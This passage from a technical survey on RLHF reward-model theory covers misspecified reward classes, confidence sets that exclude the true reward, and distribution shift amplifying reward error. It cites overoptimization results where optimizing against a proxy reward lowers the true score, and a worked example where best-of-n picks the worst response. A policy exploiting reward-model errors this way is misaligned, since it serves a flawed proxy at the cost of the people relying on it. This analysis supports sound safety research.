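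This is consistent with the bound ε² + (log N)/n. In the non-convex case the slow term is at most of order √(floor · log N / n), which is never more than the average of the floor and (log N)/n, so a bound that ignores constant factors already includes it. The slow term still matters when comparing classes. Adding it to the adapter's error, with a constant of 1, moves the adapter's crossover with the head from 4.1 million to 7.4 million comparisons and its crossover with the full matrix from 3.3 billion to 3.1 billion. The full matrix has no slow term in this example because its floor is zero.

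### Letting the network grow with the data

The crossovers suggest changing the class as comparisons accumulate, and Luo and colleagues work out how fast a network should grow. They assume the true reward depends on d inputs and has smoothness β, roughly the number of derivatives it has. For a network of fixed width, their bound on the approximation error shrinks as the depth to the power −2β/d, and their bound on the estimation error grows as the depth divided by √n. The two bounds balance when the depth grows as n^(d/(2d + 4β)), which is close to √n if d is much larger than β. They add layers rather than width because the number of parameters grows with the square of the width but only linearly with depth.

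Both errors then shrink as n^(−β/(d + 2β)), up to logarithmic factors. With ten inputs and smoothness β = 2, the rate is n^(−1/7), so halving the error takes 128 times as many comparisons and a network 5.7 times as deep. With 4,096 inputs and the same smoothness, halving the error would take 2^2050 times as many comparisons. These rates are useful only if the reward depends on a few directions among the features or is very smooth.

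Regret can fall even more slowly. Luo and colleagues bound it by the cube root of the squared reward error when they make no assumptions about how clear people's preferences are. In the ten-input example, halving that bound takes about two million times as much data. If the best response wins by a clear margin on nearly every prompt, that multiple drops back toward 128.

Part of the slowness comes from the proof method. Luo and colleagues bound the largest gap between observed and expected loss over the whole class, which gives a 1/√n rate even when the class contains the true reward. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, analyse networks whose inputs are fixed embeddings (vectors from a language model) and bound a truncated form of the same excess loss. In the most favourable version of their regularity condition, the rate for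 ten inputs and β = 2 is n^(−2/7), so halving the error takes only about 11 times as many comparisons. The theorem requires training to get close to the best possible fit and assumes that the true reward is a function of the embedding. If the embedding leaves out something people care about, a larger network on top of it cannot recover that information or remove the error floor.

In practice, the exact size of the network may not matter much. Luo and colleagues trained networks with widths from 4 to 4,096 and depths from 3 to 13 on 16,384 simulated comparisons, repeating each setting 50 times. Networks that were too small or too large did worse, but a broad range of sizes in between did almost as well as the best.

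### Measured accuracy

In a 2022 study of overoptimization, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained smaller ones, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. As they optimized against a smaller model, the stand-in's score first rose and then fell, and the peak was higher when the smaller model had more parameters. But larger language models also have better pretrained features, so these results don't isolate the effect of restricting the class.

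Later experiments use the same backbone but vary what they train. *Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared small models trained on frozen embeddings from Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, with a rank-8 LoRA version of Gemma-2B itself. One of the small models was a three-layer network with fewer than 0.6 million parameters. An existing reward model labelled between 500 and 10,000 comparisons, with error rates from 5% to 45%. When comparisons were few or noisy, the small models did as well as the LoRA model or better. They matched it throughout on harmlessness prompts. On helpfulness prompts, the LoRA model gained more from additional and cleaner labels and performed better.

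The crossover example predicts this pattern, but on the helpfulness prompts the crossover came in the thousands of comparisons instead of the millions. The small network also trained much faster, taking 28 seconds for 10,000 examples on an ordinary processor, while the LoRA model took 79 minutes on a graphics processor.

Requiring the head to be linear can also lower accuracy. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) reports results for a frozen 2.6-billion-parameter model on dialogues from Anthropic. A linear head picked the preferred reply 61.5% of the time, and a small nonlinear network that scored each reply separately picked it 64.9% of the time. A network that read both replies together, without having to give each its own reward, gained another 0.7 points, with a confidence interval that starts at zero. On these features, requiring a linear head lowered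 accuracy more than requiring a separate reward for each reply.

The average effect of replacing a head with an adapter can hide large changes in both directions. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, trained reward models both ways on comparisons written by a language model, and measured accuracy in four categories. For their own training set the results were:

| Trained part | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
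|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 82.7% | 69.6% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 74.8% |
| LoRA | 94.4% | 72.2% | 75.6% | 62.6% | 76.2% |

They report both versions for six other training sets. In all seven cases the adapter raised accuracy on chat, by 7 to 15 points, and lowered it on reasoning, by 1 to 12 points. Perhaps the adapter adjusts the features to suit the most common kind of comparison in the training data and makes them worse for other kinds. Adapters do not always hurt reasoning, though. *Tiny Reward Models* (2025) found that reasoning responded particularly well to DoRA, a close relative of LoRA, in models of about 400 million parameters.

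Accuracy may fall again if the adapter becomes too large. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) fitted adapters of five ranks to a text-embedding model with the Bradley–Terry loss. Averaged over 11 datasets, accuracy was 67.6% at rank 4, 68.3% at rank 8, 68.7% at rank 16, 67.1% at rank 32 and 63.8% at rank 64. This looks like a shift from approximation error to estimation error as the adapter grows. But the experiment used one random seed and kept the other training settings fixed, and those settings may have suited the middle ranks best.

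*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. In its experiments on classifying unsafe prompts, which used labels instead of comparisons, a better learning rate raised LoRA's accuracy by 1.9 points. With tuned rates and 15 seeds each, LoRA reached 84.5% and full fine-tuning 84.1%, a difference too small to matter. But full fine-tuning can do real harm when data is scarce enough. When Li and colleagues trained a detector of toxic prompts on only about 200 toxic examples, LoRA did clearly better than training the whole model.

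Duan and colleagues tested how much additional comparisons help when the reward class is fixed, training LoRA reward models on 40,000 and then 400,000 comparisons. Accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 68.8% to 72.1% with Gemma-2B as the backbone, and from 74.5% to 76.6% with Gemma-2-2B, a newer model of similar size. At 40,000 comparisons, switching to the newer backbone therefore raised accuracy more than collecting ten times the data.

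A stronger restriction on the reward also helped. Duan and colleagues propose a model that builds each reward from non-negative factors and favours solutions in which most factors are near zero. With 40,000 comparisons it reached 74.2% on the older backbone and 77.2% on the newer one, beating the ordinary model trained on 400,000 in both cases. A well-chosen restriction can thus reduce estimation error by more than it raises the error that more data cannot remove.

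Human choices are partly random, which limits all of these accuracies. If every pair differed by 1 in reward, even the true reward would predict only 73% of choices. Higher accuracy also does not guarantee a better policy. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), which trains linear heads on frozen features of images and text, found that retraining on the policy's own outputs made the reward model better at selecting captions but lowered its benchmark accuracy.

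None of these experiments separates approximation error from estimation error. To do so, a study would need to hold the class fixed and add comparisons until accuracy stops improving, preferably with a known true reward. Luo and colleagues know the true reward in their simulation but report only the total regret at one sample size. Sun and colleagues also know the true reward, but they stop at 10,000 comparisons, when the LoRA model is still improving on helpfulness.

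Two sample sizes are not enough to determine where accuracy levels off. The two accuracies for Duan and colleagues' ordinary Gemma-2B model imply a limit of 72.5% if its error falls toward its limit as 1/n, or 73.6% if it falls as 1/√n. Their sparse model exceeded both figures, reaching 77.0% with the same backbone and 400,000 comparisons. Either the ordinary model has a higher error floor than the sparse one, or it would keep improving for longer than these curves imply. Measurements at several larger sample sizes would be needed to tell which.

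## Likelihood confidence sets that exclude the true reward

A fitted reward is an estimate, so many methods with proven guarantees also keep a confidence set. The set contains every reward in the class that fits the comparisons nearly as well as the best-fitting one, and the learner uses the whole set to plan. The coverage of the set is the probability that it contains its target, usually the true reward. If the class is too small, a set designed for 95% coverage can have zero coverage, and more comparisons shrink the set without moving it closer to the true reward.

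### Building the set

Write ℓ(r) for the log-likelihood of all n comparisons under a reward r, and r̂ for the class member with the highest ℓ. Zhan and colleagues define the confidence set as every r in the class with

ℓ(r) ≥ ℓ(r̂) − radius,

where the radius is a constant times log(N/δ) and δ is the allowed failure probability. Take the constant to be 1. A reward with 20 weights and ten grid values per weight has log N = 46, and δ = 0.05 adds 3, so the radius is 49.

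This radius comes from applying Markov's inequality to likelihood ratios. For any candidate fixed in advance, the ratio of its likelihood to the true reward's likelihood averages 1 over repeated datasets. Because the ratio is non-negative, it exceeds N/δ with probability at most δ/N. Summing over the N candidates gives a probability of at most δ that any candidate's log-likelihood exceeds the true reward's by more than log(N/δ). For infinite classes, Zhan and colleagues apply the same argument to the upper function of each bracket, which changes only the constant.

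The argument so far does not require the true reward to belong to the class. Zhan and colleagues use realizability in the next step, where they conclude that the true reward is in the confidence set because it belongs to the class and its score is within the radius of r̂'s score.

For linear rewards, Zhu, Jiao and Jordan (2023) earlier used an ellipsoid around the fitted weights, which is longer in directions where the comparisons provide little information. Latham and Moharrami restate its radius, which is of order κ·√((d + log(1/δ))/n) for d weights when the comparisons are informative in every direction. The log-likelihood is almost quadratic near its maximum, so the ellipsoid and the likelihood confidence set behave similarly.

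### Why pessimism and optimism need the truth inside

An offline learner cannot collect more comparisons, so it plans pessimistically. Zhan and colleagues score each policy by its average reward minus that of a reference policy, because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. They find the lowest score each policy gets under any reward in the confidence set, and return the policy whose lowest score is highest.

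If the set contains the true reward, a policy's true score is at least its lowest score over the set, called its floor. The returned policy's floor is at least as high as that of any target policy, so the returned policy falls short of the target by at most the gap between the target's true score and its floor. Errors about responses the target never produces do not loosen this bound. The returned policy is also at least as good as the reference policy, whose floor is zero.

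Zhan and colleagues also rely on realizability when they bound that gap. They need every reward in the set to predict the comparisons nearly as well as the true reward does, which follows if r̂ has at least as high a likelihood as the true reward. This always holds when the reward class contains the true reward, but otherwise the likelihood of r̂ can be far lower.

An online learner chooses what to compare next, and it uses its confidence set optimistically. *Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) fits win probabilities directly by least squares. Its confidence set contains the functions whose predictions on past pairs have a total squared difference from the fitted ones of at most 8·log(2KN/δ) over K rounds. When the only decision is which response to write, a policy remains a candidate if its estimated win probability against every other policy, plus a bonus for uncertainty,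 is at least 1/2. The bonus is the largest disagreement between two functions in the set. The learner then runs the two candidates whose comparison is most uncertain.

The best policy has a true probability of at least one half of beating any other policy. If the confidence set contains the true win probabilities, the bonus covers the estimation error and the best policy passes the test. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that their class contains the true preference function. If it doesn't, the best policy can fail the test, and because the learner runs only policies that pass, it may never collect the comparisons that would correct the mistake.

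For example, take the class (α, −α, 0) for three responses with true rewards (1, 2, 0), and suppose the learner starts with many logged comparisons between responses 1 and 3. Fitting α to these comparisons gives a value near 1, which implies that response 2 beats response 1 only 12% of the time, when the true rate is 73%. Once the bonus is small, only response 1 remains a candidate. The learner then compares response 1 with itself, which gives no information about the rewards.

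### How a nearly correct reward drops out

The set contains only members of the reward class, so a true reward outside the class is outside the set at any radius. Ordinary data can also exclude the class member closest to the true reward, which would be nearly as good to keep because it is within ε of the true reward on every response.

The closest member's reward differences can be off by up to 2ε. Its expected loss in log-likelihood per comparison is the KL divergence between the true and predicted win probabilities. This is at most one eighth of the squared error in the reward difference, or (2ε)²/8 = ε²/2. Over n comparisons, the expected deficit can therefore reach nε²/2, while the radius stays at log(N/δ).

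With ε = 0.1, the deficit is at most about 0.005 per comparison, so the total deficit can reach a radius of 50 after about 10,000 comparisons. In general, it can reach the radius after n = 2·log(N/δ)/ε² comparisons. The table gives n for linear rewards with ten grid values per weight and δ = 0.05.

| Weights | Radius | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49 | 2,500 | 9,800 | 39,000 |
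| 200 | 464 | 23,000 | 93,000 | 370,000 |
| 4,096 | 9,434 | 470,000 | 1.9 million | 7.5 million |

A smaller class has a smaller radius and usually a larger ε, and both make the failure occur with fewer comparisons. These sample sizes are about twice the sample sizes at which the approximation error ε² equals the estimation error (log N)/n. In the worst case, the set therefore loses its closest member at roughly the sample size where further comparisons stop improving the fit.

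Chance matters little at these sizes. In the case with ε = 0.1, the deficit after 20,000 comparisons averages 100 with a standard deviation of about 14, so it almost certainly exceeds 50. A larger constant in the radius only postpones the failure. For the least-squares set of Chen and colleagues, which has a factor of 8, the failure occurs at about 200,000 comparisons with the same ε and log N = 46.

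On most datasets, the closest member loses less than in the worst case. If its errors on the two responses are independent and spread evenly between −ε and ε, it loses only about ε²/12 per comparison, a sixth of the maximum. The set also measures deficits from r̂ rather than from the true reward, so the closest member's deficit reaches the full loss only if some other member fits the compared pairs almost perfectly. This can easily happen when people compare only a few kinds of pairs.

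In the three-response example, how long the closest member stays in the confidence set depends heavily on which pairs people compare. The closest member has α = −0.5, and ε is 0.75. Covering the range of α with 100 values gives a radius of log(100/0.05) = 7.6. If people compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit is α = −0.43. The closest member loses only 0.0012 in log-likelihood per comparison relative to that fit, so it stays in the set for about 6,400 comparisons. If people compare only responses 1 and 3, the best fit is α = 1. The closest member then loses 0.257 per comparison, not far below the limit of 0.281, and drops out after about 30 comparisons.

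### A floor above the true value

As comparisons accumulate, the confidence set shrinks around the best-fitting reward, the KL projection of the true preferences onto the class. Every lower bound computed from the set then approaches the score under that reward, and this score can be higher than the true one.

Suppose people compare responses 1 and 3 ten thousand times, and the reference policy writes each of the three responses a third of the time. The confidence set contains the values of α between about 0.91 and 1.09. The reference policy averages zero under any reward (α, −α, 0), so always writing response 1 beats it by α, which has a floor of 0.91. The pessimistic learner chooses this policy, with a guarantee of at least that gain. But response 1 and the reference policy both have an average true reward of 1, so the actual gain is zero. Response 2 has a true advantage of 1 over the reference,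 but its floor is −1.09. With the class (α, 2α, 0), which contains the true reward, the same data and radius would give response 2 a correct floor of 0.91, close to its true advantage.

False lower bounds matter most when people use them as certificates. Latham and Moharrami want to raise one group's reward while keeping another group's average above a threshold. Under one of their certificates, a policy passes if its fitted average for the second group exceeds the threshold by more than a margin taken from the confidence set. Suppose the threshold is 0.50, the fitted average is 0.80 and the margin is 0.20, so the policy passes with 0.10 to spare. With a hundred times the data and the same fitted average, the margin falls to 0.02 and the policy passes with 0.28 to spare. If the narrow class makes the fitted average too high by 0.40, the true average is 0.40 in both cases, which is below the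 threshold, and the extra data only makes the false certificate look safer. Latham and Moharrami warn that under misspecification such bounds must also include the approximation error, which need not vanish with more data.

### Enlarging the radius

The obvious repair is to add enough to the radius to keep the closest member, r̄, in the set. Its deficit splits into two parts:

ℓ(r̂) − ℓ(r̄) = [ℓ(r̂) − ℓ(truth)] + [ℓ(truth) − ℓ(r̄)].

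The likelihood-ratio argument bounds the first part by log(N/δ), even when the truth is outside the class. The second part averages at most nε²/2. It exceeds that figure by more than ε·√(2n·log(1/δ)) with probability at most δ, by Hoeffding's inequality, because the two outcomes of a comparison change it by amounts that differ by at most 2ε. Since 2√(ab) never exceeds a + b, the total is at most

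log(N/δ) + log(1/δ) + nε².

A set with this radius contains r̄ with probability at least 1 − 2δ. For 20 weights, ε = 0.1 and 10,000 comparisons, the radius is 152 instead of 49. The argument applies to finite classes and independent comparisons. The published guarantees of Zhan, Chen, Latham and their coauthors assume realizability, so their radii don't include the extra term.

Even with r̄ in the set, the floors can be invalid, because r̄ can overrate a policy relative to the reference by up to 2ε. In the three-response example, every reward in the class gives the policy that always writes response 3 a score of exactly zero, but that policy's true score is −1. No radius gives a correct floor for it, but subtracting 2ε = 1.5 does. With r̄ in the set and 2ε subtracted from the floors, the pessimism argument holds, and the bound on the final policy's shortfall grows by 2ε.

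The larger problem is that the set stops shrinking. The radius now grows in proportion to n, so a reward can stay in the set while losing about ε² of log-likelihood per comparison, however much data arrives. With ε = 0.1 and a single pair that people choose between evenly, the set includes rewards whose difference on that pair is wrong by up to 0.28. If the pair makes up only 1% of the comparisons and a reward fits all the others perfectly, its error on the rare pair can reach 3.3, which means it predicts a 96% chance of winning where the true chance is 50%.

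A set this wide can also replace a good decision with a worse one. With equal counts of the three pairs, the ordinary set settles around α = −0.43, and a pessimistic learner correctly chooses response 2. With ε = 0.75, the enlarged radius allows the loss to increase by up to 0.56 per comparison. Setting α to 0 increases it by 0.04 and setting α to 1 increases it by 0.47, so the set always contains rewards that rank response 2 last. The safest policies are now those that write responses 1 and 2 equally often, all of which have a floor of zero before the 2ε correction. They include the reference policy, with a true average reward of 1, and the policy that always writes response 3, with a true average of 0. The learner cannot tell them apart. On this dataset, an allowance of only 0.0012 per comparison would be enough to include r̄, but nobody could know that without knowing the true reward.

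### An enlarged radius for numerical rewards

Enlarged radii were used earlier in problems with numerical feedback. *Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* (Wang, Salakhutdinov and Yang, 2020) studies an agent that takes T steps in episodes of length H and observes a numerical reward at each step. The agent estimates the long-run value of each action by least squares and adds the width of a confidence set as an optimistic bonus. The paper's misspecified version assumes that some class member is always within ε of the quantity being estimated. The only change to the algorithm is that the radius gains a term proportional to ε·H·T.

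The regret bound then gains a term √(D·H·ε)·T, where D is the eluder dimension, a measure of how often a learner that has fitted all earlier observations can still mispredict the next one. For ε = 0.01 and D = H = 1, this is 0.1 per step, ten times ε. The added radius is proportional to ε rather than ε² because of a loose step in the proof, where Wang and colleagues bound a difference of squared losses by a difference of their roots times a sum that includes all the label noise. Separating the noise, which averages out, would leave a term of order T·ε², as in the calculation for comparisons.

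Wang and colleagues also state their misspecified confidence lemma too strongly. They place the quantity being estimated in a set of class members, but it may lie outside the class. They prove that the quantity is close to the fitted function on past data, so its nearest class member is in a slightly larger set. Using that member instead adds an error of at most ε per step, which is small compared with the loss already in the bound.

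Li and Yang (2023), in *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning*, explicitly target the best approximation in the class. The radius of their confidence set is the sum of a statistical term and a bias term. Over K episodes, they obtain regret of order √K + K·ε, up to factors for the episode length and the complexity of the class, so the lasting loss per episode is proportional to ε, not √ε. They require the approximation error to be small only on average over the situations that each policy reaches.

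Setting any of these radii requires a value for ε. Li and Yang avoid having to know ε in advance by trying guesses of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, running more episodes for each smaller guess. When the average reward changes too much from one guess to the next, the agent returns to the previous policy and keeps it. This method requires an estimate of each new policy's value. A learner that can request new comparisons might test successive policies against each other instead, but a learner with a fixed dataset can't do this.

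The comparisons also cannot give an upper bound on ε. Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026) explain in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* that, for a broad family of statistical models, data can give a lower bound on the size of misspecification but never an upper bound. For example, when people compare only responses 1 and 3, the class (α, −α, 0) fits perfectly and the data are consistent with ε = 0, although ε is 0.75.

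Andrews and colleagues show that a set of all parameters whose total misfit is below a fixed limit narrows as the evidence against the model grows. If the limit is 0.010 per comparison and the best-fitting reward has a loss of 0.009, hardly any other reward qualifies, and the set looks precise because the class fits badly. The enlarged set for comparisons avoids this because it limits each reward's loss relative to that of r̂.

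In practice, people may tune the radius, as Wang and colleagues suggest when the eluder dimension is unknown. Zhan and colleagues' practical version replaces the set with a penalty on unlikely rewards, and the penalty's weight serves the same purpose as the radius.

### Intervals for the best-fitting reward

Another approach is to construct a confidence set for the best-fitting reward instead of the true one, which the sandwich formula does for smooth models. With 10,000 comparisons spread equally over the three pairs, its 95% interval for α runs from about −0.46 to −0.40. In this class α is also the difference in reward between responses 1 and 3, whose true value is 1, so the interval excludes it. The sandwich standard error is 0.0149, compared with 0.0151 from the formula that assumes a correct model, so the correction hardly changes the interval here.

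But a learner needs to know about the true reward to choose a policy. Andrews and colleagues ask when a Bayesian decision-maker who knew the data distribution exactly would act as if the best-fitting value were true. Within the class of priors they study, the decision-maker does this only if they believe misspecification is negligible, and the result no longer holds when the prior changes slightly.

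Universal inference looks more promising because it makes almost no regularity assumptions. *On the Precise Asymptotics of Universal Inference* (Takatsu, 2025) describes a version that splits the data in two and fits a reward to the first half. It then keeps every class member whose log-likelihood on the second half is no more than log(1/δ) below the fit's. The fit is fixed before the second half is used, so no sum over candidates is needed and the radius does not depend on N. For δ = 0.05, the radius is 3.0, and the set has at least 95% coverage at any sample size if the class contains the truth.

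Under misspecification, the small radius lets the set exclude r̄ after fewer comparisons. If the first-half fit is close to the best-fitting reward and r̄ loses 0.005 per comparison, 600 comparisons in the second half are enough to exclude it, compared with 10,000 for a radius of 50. The set does not reliably cover the best-fitting reward either. In the earlier class of two candidates, one predicts a 40% win rate for response a and the other predicts 60%. With 10,000 comparisons split into two equal halves and a true win rate of 50.05%, the better candidate, 60%, drops out of the set about 20% of the time, because both halves can favor the other one by chance. It drops out about 5% of the time at a true win rate of 50.5%, and almost never at 52%. Coverage therefore depends on the unknown truth and can fall well below 95%.

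Takatsu finds that in smooth models coverage is often too high instead, approaching 100% whatever level the user requested. The paper's remedy rescales the test by its estimated variability and corrects its bias, which restores the requested coverage when the estimation errors are small enough. The target is still the best-fitting parameter, so the corrected set can exclude the true reward difference, just as the sandwich interval can.

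Andrews and colleagues construct intervals meant to cover the true parameter. Each interval is centered on the best-fitting value, and its width is proportional to the square root of the remaining misfit, so a worse fit gives a wider interval. The stated coverage is an average over their class of priors and does not hold for every possible true value. They prove this coverage for models whose equations are linear in the parameters. Reward fitting resembles these models when one works with log-odds. The method also needs more distinct pairs than parameters. If people compare only responses 1 and 3, the class (α, −α, 0) fits exactly, so there is no misfit to set the width.

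## From comparison data to a new policy: how distribution shift magnifies the error

The bounds so far mostly control a reward's error on the pairs people compared, but training moves the policy toward responses that may be rare among those pairs.

The density ratio C is the largest factor by which the new policy raises the probability of any response. If the new policy draws 100 samples from the reference policy and keeps the best, C is at most 100, because each response has only 100 chances to appear. With KL-regularized training and fitted rewards between 0 and 1, C is at most e^(1/β), or about 148 for β = 0.2.

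When the reward class contains the true reward, a large C only raises the amount of data needed. When the class does not contain it, there is an error that more data does not remove, and the shift can multiply that error by C. Amortila and colleagues call this misspecification amplification.

### A good function that least squares rejects

Amortila and colleagues study regression with numerical labels. The learner sees n labelled examples from one distribution of inputs and then has to predict labels for inputs from another. The average label for a given input stays the same, but any input may become up to C times as common. The class has N functions, and one of them is within ε of the true average label at every input.

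With unlimited data, least squares picks the function in the class with the smallest squared error on the old distribution. That error is at most ε², because some function in the class has an error no larger than this. The squared error on the new distribution is therefore at most Cε². An example with two functions comes arbitrarily close to this bound.

Take ε = 0.05 and C = 100. The inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every label is a fair coin flip coded as 0 or 1, so the correct prediction is always 0.5. The new distribution contains only inputs below 0.01. The class contains two functions. The flat one predicts 0.55 everywhere, and the spiked one predicts 0.9 for inputs below 0.01 and 0.5 elsewhere.

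| Function | Error below 0.01 | Error elsewhere | Squared error, old distribution | Squared error, new distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Spiked | 0.4 | 0 | 0.0016 | 0.16 |

Least squares prefers the spiked function, whose squared error on the new distribution is 64 times as large. It picks the spiked function more often as data grows, about two thirds of the time with 1,000 labels and 98% of the time with 20,000. It would still prefer the spiked function with a spike of any height below √C·ε = 0.5, so that function's squared error on the new distribution can approach Cε² = 0.25.

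Other standard methods do not solve the problem. Allowing mixtures of the two functions, which would make the class convex, only reduces the error. With the spike at its limit, the best mixture on the old data gives each function equal weight, and its squared error on the new distribution is (√C + 1)²·ε²/4, or 0.076. Minimizing the largest residual instead of the average one fails because of noise. If the label is 1 a quarter of the time, the correct prediction of 0.25 has a largest residual of 0.75, so this method would give a prediction of 0.5 instead. Comparisons have the same kind of noise, since each one ends in a win or a loss.

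The largest ratio can overstate the danger when the shift is only partial. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the error in a policy's average reward by the root mean squared error on the training data times √(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the new and old distributions. For the spiked function and a complete shift, this gives 10 × 0.04 = 0.4, which equals the true error. If only a tenth of the new inputs fall below 0.01, the largest ratio is 10, but the multiplier √(1 + χ²) is 1.35. The bound is then 0.054, and the true average error is 0.04. Tang and colleagues point out that the training error in this formula usually cannot be determined from comparisons alone, because it is measured against the true reward.

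### Disagreement-based regression

The spiked function wins by being slightly better on 99% of the inputs, which outweighs a large error on the other 1%. Amortila and colleagues remove this advantage by ignoring small differences between candidates. Their method, disagreement-based regression, works as follows:

- For each pair of functions f and g, keep only the examples where their predictions differ by at least a threshold τ.
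- Add up the squared loss of f minus the squared loss of g on those examples, and divide by n.
- Give f the worst of these values over all g, and choose the function whose worst value is lowest.

In the example, the two functions differ by 0.05 on inputs above 0.01, so a threshold of 3ε = 0.15 discards all of those inputs. On inputs below 0.01, the functions differ by 0.35 and the flat function has the lower expected loss. The method picks the flat function about 91% of the time with 1,000 labels and more than 99% of the time with 5,000.

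For any finite class, with τ = 3ε, Amortila and colleagues prove that the squared error on the new distribution is at most

17ε² + constant · C · log(N/δ)/n.

With ε = 0.05 and unlimited data, the new bound is 0.0425 for every C, while least squares can reach 0.25 at C = 100. The new bound is better than the least-squares guarantee only if C is above 17. It does not require knowing the new distribution in advance.

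Let f̄ be the function within ε of the truth. Wherever another candidate differs from f̄ by at least 3ε, that candidate is wrong by at least 2ε and f̄ by at most ε, so f̄ has the lower expected loss on the examples the filter keeps. In a finite sample, another candidate can have a lower loss than f̄ by chance, but only by an amount of order log(N/δ)/n, because the variance of each loss difference is at most 12 times its mean. The chosen function's worst value is no higher than that of f̄, so its excess loss against f̄ is also of order log(N/δ)/n.

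The chosen function can therefore be wrong by more than 4ε only on a share of the old inputs that shrinks like 1/n. A shift can multiply that share by C, but it still goes to zero. Everywhere else the squared error is at most 16ε², and converting excess loss back into total loss adds another ε². Least squares doesn't guarantee this, because the spiked function is wrong by 8ε on 1% of the inputs no matter how much data there is.

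### What the guarantee requires

Disagreement-based regression is not yet practical. The filter makes the objective discontinuous and non-convex, and Amortila and colleagues know of no efficient way to minimize it. An exhaustive search over a class of ten billion functions would have to check 10^20 pairs. They prove the theorem only for finite classes but expect it to extend to infinite ones.

The constants are large too. With C = 100, two functions and a 5% failure probability, the statistical term in the proof takes about 550,000 labels to fall to 0.0425, far more than the method needs in the example. A variant with τ = 2ε reduces 17ε² to 10ε², but its statistical term shrinks more slowly, as 1/√n instead of 1/n. The best possible constant is unknown.

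The theorem also requires some function in the class to be close to the truth everywhere. If the class contained only the spiked function, any method that returns a member of the class would be wrong by 0.4 on the new distribution, even though that function's root mean squared error on the old data is 0.04.

The learner does not need to be given ε, however. It can run the method with thresholds of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, keeping the functions that do nearly as well as possible at each one. It then returns a function that was kept at the smallest threshold for which some function was also kept at every larger threshold. This loosens the bound only slightly. It is consistent with the earlier result that data cannot give an upper bound on misspecification, because the procedure returns a good function without measuring how good it is.

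Amortila and colleagues also use the method inside reinforcement learning algorithms with numerical rewards. In an offline algorithm, it reduces the part of the suboptimality gap due to misspecification from order ε√C to order ε, a tenfold reduction when C = 100. The guarantee holds only if C bounds the density ratio for every policy the class can induce. Under weaker conditions on the data, amplification is unavoidable, and linear problems have a separate form of amplification that grows with the number of features.

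### The same failure with comparisons

The theorem covers numerical labels and squared loss, but Bradley–Terry fitting can fail in the same way. Suppose the reference policy writes responses A and B 49.5% of the time each and a poor response R 1% of the time. The class contains two rewards:

| | A | B | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Even reward | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.3 |
| Spiked reward | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

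The even reward is within 0.05 of the true reward on every response. If both responses in each comparison come from the reference policy, the even reward's log-likelihood is about 0.0006 per comparison below the true reward's, and nearly all of that gap comes from comparisons of A with B. The spiked reward is wrong only about R, which is paired with a different response in 2% of comparisons, so its log-likelihood is only about 0.0004 below. Maximum likelihood with unlimited data therefore selects the spiked reward, which ranks R, the worst response, first. A policy that draws 100 samples and keeps the one with the highest fitted reward would output R 63% of the time, lowering its average true reward from about zero to −0.19.

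One remedy is to code wins as 1 and losses as 0 and apply disagreement-based regression to the win probabilities, using squared loss instead of likelihood. A reward within ε of the truth gives win probabilities within ε/2, so with unlimited data the squared error in win probability is at most 4.25ε². But the policy depends on reward differences, and converting the bound to reward differences multiplies it by κ². Wu and colleagues make this conversion for rewards between 0 and 1, under realizability. Their lemma uses a factor of 2e, but the argument gives its square, about 30. The bound becomes about 110ε² when reward differences are at most 1, and about 96,000ε², too large to be useful, when they can reach 5.

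A version based on the Bradley–Terry likelihood might do better. Amortila and colleagues leave other loss functions to future work, but their proof indicates what such a version would need:

- Wherever a candidate's reward differences are far enough from those of the nearly correct reward, the candidate must have the higher expected log-loss. For bounded rewards this holds once the gap exceeds (2 + √κ)·ε, which is 4.3ε for differences up to 1 and 14ε for differences up to 5.
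- The variance of the difference in log-loss must be at most a fixed multiple of its mean, or the statistical term will shrink only like 1/√n.
- The density ratio must apply to pairs of responses. If both come from the new policy, the ratio for the pair can reach C². If one still comes from the reference policy, it stays at C, which is enough to bound the new policy's gain over the reference.

If these steps are valid, the squared error in reward differences with unlimited data would be a little above (4 + √κ)²·ε². This is about 39ε² for differences up to 1 and 264ε² for differences up to 5. In the example, a threshold of 0.3 would discard the comparisons of A with B and select the even reward.

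### Weighting comparisons toward the current policy

Disagreement-based regression protects against every new policy within the density-ratio bound. In RLHF the learner has the new policy and can compute the probability of each response under it, so the learner can fit the reward model for that policy specifically. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) does this by importance weighting and assumes, as here, that the true reward is generally outside the reward class.

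Their method trains the policy for a while, then refits the reward on the original comparisons with new weights. The weight of a comparison is

[π_new(winner)/π_ref(winner)] · [π_new(loser)/π_ref(loser)],

with all four probabilities conditional on the prompt. On average, the weighted loss equals the loss on comparisons between responses from the current policy, so the refit needs no new labels. Policy training then continues with the refitted reward, and the cycle repeats.

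Suppose training has raised the probability of R from 1% to 50%. In the weighted data, half the comparisons are now between R and either A or B. The spiked reward loses 0.0099 per comparison and the even reward only 0.0003, so refitting corrects the ranking. With numerical labels, exact weights and unlimited data, the squared error on the new distribution is at most ε², compared with the bound of 17ε² for disagreement-based regression. The ε² bound holds only for the policy used to compute the weights. The policy changes as training continues, and Ackermann and colleagues do not claim that repeated reweighting, refitting and training converges to the best policy.

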